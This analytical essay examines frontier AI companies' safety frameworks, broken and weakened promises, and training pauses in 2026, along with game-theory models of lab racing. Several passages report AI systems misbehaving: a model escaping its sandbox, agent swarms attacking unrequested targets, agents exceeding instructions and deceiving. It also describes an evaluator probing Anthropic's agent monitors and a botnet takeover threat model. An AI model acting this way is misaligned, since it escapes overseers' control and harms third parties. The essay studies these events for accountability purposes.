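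The grades largely reflect the panel's views on what companies ought to do. One panellist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous", and a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. That finding is more useful here than the grades because it is factual and readers can check it against the companies' frameworks.

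| Company | White House commitments, disclosed conduct to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework text (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | Place among nine companies, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
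| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 7th |

A dash means that the scorecard did not cover the company. OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures, which is some evidence of a real difference, though companies also score higher on all three if they publish a lot. Below them, the order depends on the measure. Meta's framework scored slightly above Google DeepMind's because it describes possible attacks in more detail and leaves less to discretion, but Meta scored below Google DeepMind on the other two measures.

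METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, compares the companies' frameworks without scoring them. METR has learned more about companies' conduct by working inside one. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by scoring public documents.

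### Missed and disputed promises

The simplest promise to check is the one companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had still not done so, including all three Chinese ones. METR notes that two companies without a full framework had published something related. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI.

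xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. Its fuller version came in August 2025, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of breaches documented by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. The new version contained an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher countered that a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, may pose a greater risk of escaping control. The number made the problem easy to see, but xAI still decided which models it covered.

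OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this ability, so neither it nor anyone else could test well whether the exception applied.

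Google's case the same month depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's tests still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found the mode safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, which the public evidence suggests but does not prove.

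In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to assign each new model a risk tier in all four categories of its *Frontier Governance Framework*: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had published the framework in May to comply with California's new AI law. It then published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

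OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It pointed to the tests it had published under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project, a watchdog, said the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. As it had over GPT-5.3-Codex, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

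These cases cannot show how often companies break their promises. Most come from a single watchdog that looks for breaches, and nobody has compiled an equally careful list of promises kept. In three of the cases, the company interpreted the rule narrowly and denied breaking it. No outside body had the power to settle the question before the release.

### A promise that cost OpenAI time

The best evidence that companies keep their promises also concerns GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would test the model further and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks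 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It delayed some larger training runs for later versions until 28 August.

Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. OpenAI rated the model Critical and limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

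OpenAI lost time to these delays in a fiercely competitive market. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk. It is hard to say how far the written promise caused the slowdown, because the company had just had a serious security incident that might have forced a pause anyway. When chief executive Sam Altman explained the decision, he cited a looser promise, to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety work, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

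It is also unclear whether Astra would have passed OpenAI's original 2023 release rule, which left less to the company's judgement than the current one.

### Promises that change before they bind

A company can avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first, so a record of broken promises will miss some of the commitments that companies have backed away from. To measure these changes, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version Zhu could find of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions at seven of the companies. When a revision materially changed an existing commitment, it weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments companies added also count as changes.

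Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. In the eight revisions that came with such an account, companies left out 64% of material changes. The share falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed counts as disclosure. Companies left out 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a model that could speed up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

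The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and settled disputed cases himself, and no second person coded the texts independently. When he had two other Claude models code a sample, the percentages changed by a few points but the overall pattern stayed the same. The figures also leave out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0, which dropped the duty to pause.

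Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a company can appear to keep a strict promise because its staff are reluctant to find that the condition that triggers it has been met.

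### Which promises companies keep

Companies have best kept the promises that also help them sell their products. They all describe what their models can do, and most of those whose models generate images or audio have adopted ways to label the output. Six of the eight White House signatories with such models sit on the steering committee of the main industry standard for labelling. Buyers and publishers want these labels, so the companies would probably have adopted many of them without a pledge.

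Commercial interest explains only part of the pattern. OpenAI delayed Astra at some cost, but when it released the model, it left out four risk tiers that it could have published with almost no effort. Publishing a tier for loss of control might have embarrassed the company or given a regulator something to act on. Companies seem least reliable when keeping a promise would give outsiders a way to judge them. Anthropic's decision to let METR attack its monitoring systems is an exception.

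OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version, Zhu found only a clause that let the company use outside testers at its discretion. OpenAI did not include this change in its list of 12 changes.

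## How one company's strict rule can spread to its rivals

Even when a lab keeps a safety promise, the promise covers only that lab's models. Anthropic has always justified its strict rules partly by their effect on other companies, which it calls a race to the top. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fullest account of how this should work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November. In his view, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then push other companies to match it. He rejects the idea that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

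### How the pressure is supposed to work

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice X. He asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This is plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, and a lab that keeps losing them has a commercial reason to find out why.

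But Amodei doesn't say what X was in any particular case, or which company changed. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals may overestimate how much X matters, because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, which gives candidates a reason to cite X whatever really attracted them. That mistake would still help safety until a rival noticed that it was losing people over something else.

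Amodei says only that a similar dynamic sometimes operates with customers and the media. Customers mostly reward safety that protects them, such as an AI agent that stays within its instructions, rather than safeguards against bioweapons. Reporters can press labs on bioweapons safeguards by asking one lab why it lacks a safeguard that another has.

A company can also make a practice easier for rivals to adopt by publishing how it works. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic reported that some other companies had adopted classifiers against bioweapons misuse that resemble its own. A rival that reads the research doesn't have to discover what works, though it still has to pay for the computing to run it. OpenAI gave an idea of such running costs in August 2026, when it described a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing. It estimated that the monitoring added about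 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Finally, a working practice gives legislators a model. Once several companies follow it, opponents of a law requiring it can't easily argue that nobody could comply. This can happen even if the companies' promises are weak, since legislators need to know only that the practice is feasible. Anthropic believes its policy helped the new American and European rules in this way, though the duty they impose to publish a framework is much smaller than the company's original promise to pause.

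Anthropic had planned to show governments and other labs the evidence when a model reached a dangerous threshold, and to urge them to act as well. It now says this mostly failed because its test results were ambiguous and made "a weak external case" for action by others.

Amodei also concedes that a strict company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's example encourages others to copy both its safety practices and its race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's remark that the race to the top still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

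### Did rivals copy Anthropic's first policy?

Anthropic's main evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI's followed after three months and Google DeepMind's after eight. This timing is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with other explanations.

The companies may have drawn on a common source. ARC Evals, the research group whose ideas shaped Anthropic's policy, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release and was publicly promoting this kind of policy in September 2023. Governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety policies. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish theirs before its summit that November, and in late October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, OpenAI announced that it was writing one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit,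 where companies promised governments that they would have one. OpenAI and Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for dangerous abilities, and a company that runs such tests eventually has to decide how to respond to a bad result.

There seems to be no independent study of which explanation matters most. Testimony from the people who wrote the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks would help, as would finding in either one a provision so peculiar to Anthropic's policy that another company was unlikely to have invented it independently. The three frameworks clearly share only the general form of thresholds and tests. Anthropic probably made the frameworks appear sooner and partly shaped them, but government pressure might well have produced something similar by the time of the Seoul summit.

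One company's example could lower standards as well as raise them. Other labs have weakened their pledges to pause, as Anthropic did, but here too the timing is weak evidence of influence, since OpenAI loosened its release rule ten months before Anthropic weakened its pledge.

### The training pauses of August 2026

The autumn of 2026 provides a better test, because the companies acted within weeks of one another and explained themselves in public. OpenAI was the first to announce a slowdown, a two-week halt in some training after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traced the halt to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

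The halt affected reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company used smaller runs to observe its models' behaviour and check its safeguards. 刘 also noted that some people discussing the news online suspected labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such an excuse from a real safety pause.

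At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Nolan called it the second of the leading labs to disclose such a step. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example in making the pause public, but each company had its own incidents to deal with, and these explain the pauses at least as well as imitation does.

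OpenAI was also considering a wider slowdown before Amodei proposed one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay came out, that Sam Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

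He thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first called for one. Models were then too weak to show researchers how a dangerous AI might behave, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could therefore, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

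1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab hosts a team of them on a continuing basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and customers have since sued four labs over the slowdown.
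3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

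Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, whatever other companies did. Amodei called this step the key to verification, since a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The step was also the least likely to make Anthropic lose its lead. Evaluators take up staff time and see confidential information, but their presence doesn't in itself delay a model.

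### What rivals endorsed and what they did

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the response to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

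These endorsements committed nobody to a particular speed. The chiefs also had reasons to speak up that were unrelated to Anthropic's example. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the technology, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official who suspected a bid for favourable regulation, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

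Altman made one specific promise, that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators, which he called a "great idea." He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety. Musk and Hassabis offered nothing as specific in the posts Berkowitz quoted, and neither of their companies seems to have announced an embedded team or a training delay by early December.

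Anthropic began acting on its own promise within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

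METR soon used that freedom, publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published the same day, showed the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

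Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and that it is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which answers part of this criticism. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end METR's role, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

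OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They would work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and could talk to employees. Altman had promised "employee level" access, and safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he too judged that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

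This is the clearest case of one lab's practice spreading to another. Altman responded directly to Anthropic's commitment, and OpenAI then did part of what he had promised. But there were other influences too. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, whose signatories had promised to work with outside evaluators. Labs had also tried something similar before, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's commitment seems to have moved OpenAI further in a direction it was already going.

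In late September, OpenAI again paused work on its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Altman had endorsed pacing less than two weeks earlier, but this pause, like the one in August, followed a failure that the company had to repair in any case.

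### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's next slowdown. In his November essay, he revealed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January 2027. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

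He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the announcement came only 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which had raised $81 billion. The company was telling new shareholders that training of its next model would start late.

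Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic loses by the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. The embedded evaluators might be able to settle the question by comparing the delay with earlier training plans, if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

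Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by lengthening each cycle in which a new model helps build the next. The rule restricts only this kind of research, so Anthropic can apparently sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic presumably also decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

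Amodei proposed that legislation require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The difference makes sense if Anthropic fears falling behind, since a law would hold back its American rivals too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his research group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate what each measure would achieve.

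| Measure | Status | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei's proposal for law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, whereas a waiting period holds up every new generation of models. All these figures are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even so, the estimates suggest that the announcement that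 sounded like the biggest sacrifice may slow AI down the least.

### Whether to slow down or stop

Lifland welcomed the waiting period but thought Amodei's overall plan fell well short. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough without an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, the group thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

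Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that delay would postpone great benefits, such as cures for major diseases. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. In his September essay he accepted that China's progress limits even a moderate slowdown. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

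A reader of StanislavKrym's post used a numerical example to argue against stopping alone. Suppose a careful lab thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. If the others will continue anyway, the careful lab lowers the chance of a good outcome by dropping out. The conclusion depends on that 20-point gap, and a lab is poorly placed to judge how much safer it is than its rivals.

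Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but by his own estimate the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies could take the full time he wants only if China also agreed to slow down or if export controls on advanced chips slowed its progress.

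## What happens when competitors do not follow

A lab that keeps strict rules while its rivals don't will lose sales and time, and may not make the world much safer. A small game with invented numbers illustrates why its rivals choose not to adopt such rules.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs evenly split a market worth 100, and each chooses strict or lax safety rules. Strict rules cost a lab 5. If only one lab is strict, it also loses 20 of its 50 in sales to the rival, perhaps because its models come out later or refuse more requests. Each lax lab adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each lab 100, which is an expected cost of 10 per lab.

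| | Lab B is strict | Lab B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is strict | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| Lab A is lax | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

When both labs are strict, each has 50 in sales and pays 5 for its rules, leaving 45. When only one is strict, it has 30 in sales, pays 5 for its rules and bears an expected 10 in damage because its rival is lax, leaving 15. The rival has 70 in sales and bears the same expected damage, leaving 60. When both are lax, each has 50 in sales and bears an expected 20 in damage because the risk doubles, leaving 30.

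If lab B is strict, lab A gets 60 by going lax and 45 by staying strict. If B is lax, A gets 30 by going lax and 15 by staying strict. A gets 15 more by going lax in either case, and the same is true for B, so both go lax and each gets 30, when each could have had 45 if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both labs fully understand the danger. A lab that goes lax gains 25 in sales and savings and takes on 10 of extra risk, but it has no reason to count the 30 its rival loses.

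A reward of more than 15 for strictness makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. With a reward of 16, perhaps from customers who pay more for a careful supplier, a lab beside a strict rival gets 61 if it is strict and 60 if it is lax. Beside a lax rival, it gets 31 or 30. A fine of 16 on every lax lab works equally well, since a lax lab then gets 44 or 14, while a strict one gets 45 or 15. If the fine works, no lab has to pay it, but someone has to keep paying the reward.

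The pressures that Anthropic relies on for a race to the top need a strict lab for comparison. A reporter can hardly ask one lab why it lacks a safeguard if no other lab has it. Suppose these pressures reduce a lax lab's payoff by 20 when its rival is strict, and by nothing when both are lax. Being lax beside a strict rival now brings 40 instead of 60, so two strict labs will both stay strict at 45. But two lax labs will also stay lax, because the first to become strict would still see its payoff fall from 30 to 15. A lab that is unsure what its rival will do should choose strictness only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. A race to the top might therefore never start, even though it could last for years once both labs had joined it.

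The game includes only the two labs' payoffs. If the disaster would also cause outsiders a loss of 1,000, each lax lab imposes an expected loss of 100 on them, which equals the value of the whole market. The labs' choices would still be the same.

### Racing to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a harsher contest, in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

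Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, every team chooses the safety level s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters to winning relative to cutting corners. Safety therefore rises with μ and falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows.

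The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the ground a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

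Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

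In the two-lab game, the 20 in lost sales has a similar effect to a low μ. If the only strict lab lost less than 5 in sales, it would do better to stay strict. In both models, strict rules are therefore easier to sustain when they do little harm to a lab's competitive position.

Armstrong and colleagues also made assumptions that don't fit today's industry well. In their model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race ends when one team finishes, so no rival releases an equally capable system a few months later. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work makes a product easier to sell. The teams judge the risk correctly and can't make agreements, and no government can punish them. The paper suggests adding uncertainty about capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, and decisions made over time. The model is better evidence of whether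 each factor raises or lowers the risk than of how large any real risk is.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic cited a collective action problem when it dropped its duty to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

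The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the two differ more as models become more capable. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It expects these protections to meet its industry recommendation.

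Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers protect the weights of models that could help expert teams create new and worse weapons to roughly RAND's Security Level 4. Williams and Freund describe this as protection against theft by state-level adversaries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic itself promises only to apply its ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such weapons threats.

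The gap between what Anthropic thinks developers should do and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that could automate the work of large research teams. It thinks a developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It promises measures such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

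Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to replace some of the pressure that the duty to pause had created. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. By 2 April, it had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is much easier than making it succeed, so meeting these goals is little evidence of how demanding the roadmap is.

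The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. If Anthropic uses this argument and considers industry-wide risk high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

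Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions.

Anthropic also dropped some smaller commitments. Williams and Freund note that the policy no longer requires a documented safety case at the lower threshold for AI research, and that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's list without explanation.

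### Why Anthropic would not promise to pause alone

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: it could not determine from its tests whether a model was dangerous, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

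Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller, more personal explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

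Karnofsky thought such a pause would probably fail as a warning to others, because Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months after it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. He expected a lab that stopped on such uncertain evidence to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance.

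He also denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the two-lab game, a lab that expects each lax competitor to add less than 2.5 points of risk, rather than 10, would prefer both labs to be lax than both to be strict. It therefore has no reason to accept a deal that makes both strict, even if it trusts the other lab to keep its promise. Only a reward, a penalty or better evidence of the danger would change its choice.

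Karnofsky saw the revision mainly as a repair of design flaws and had been pressing for it since February 2025. According to him, it was not prompted by a sudden rise in danger or fresh disappointment about regulation. Staff had worked hard on the ASL-3 safeguards because the target was demanding but achievable. The next level seemed so far out of reach that they could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or hope that it wouldn't apply soon.

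### The versions since February

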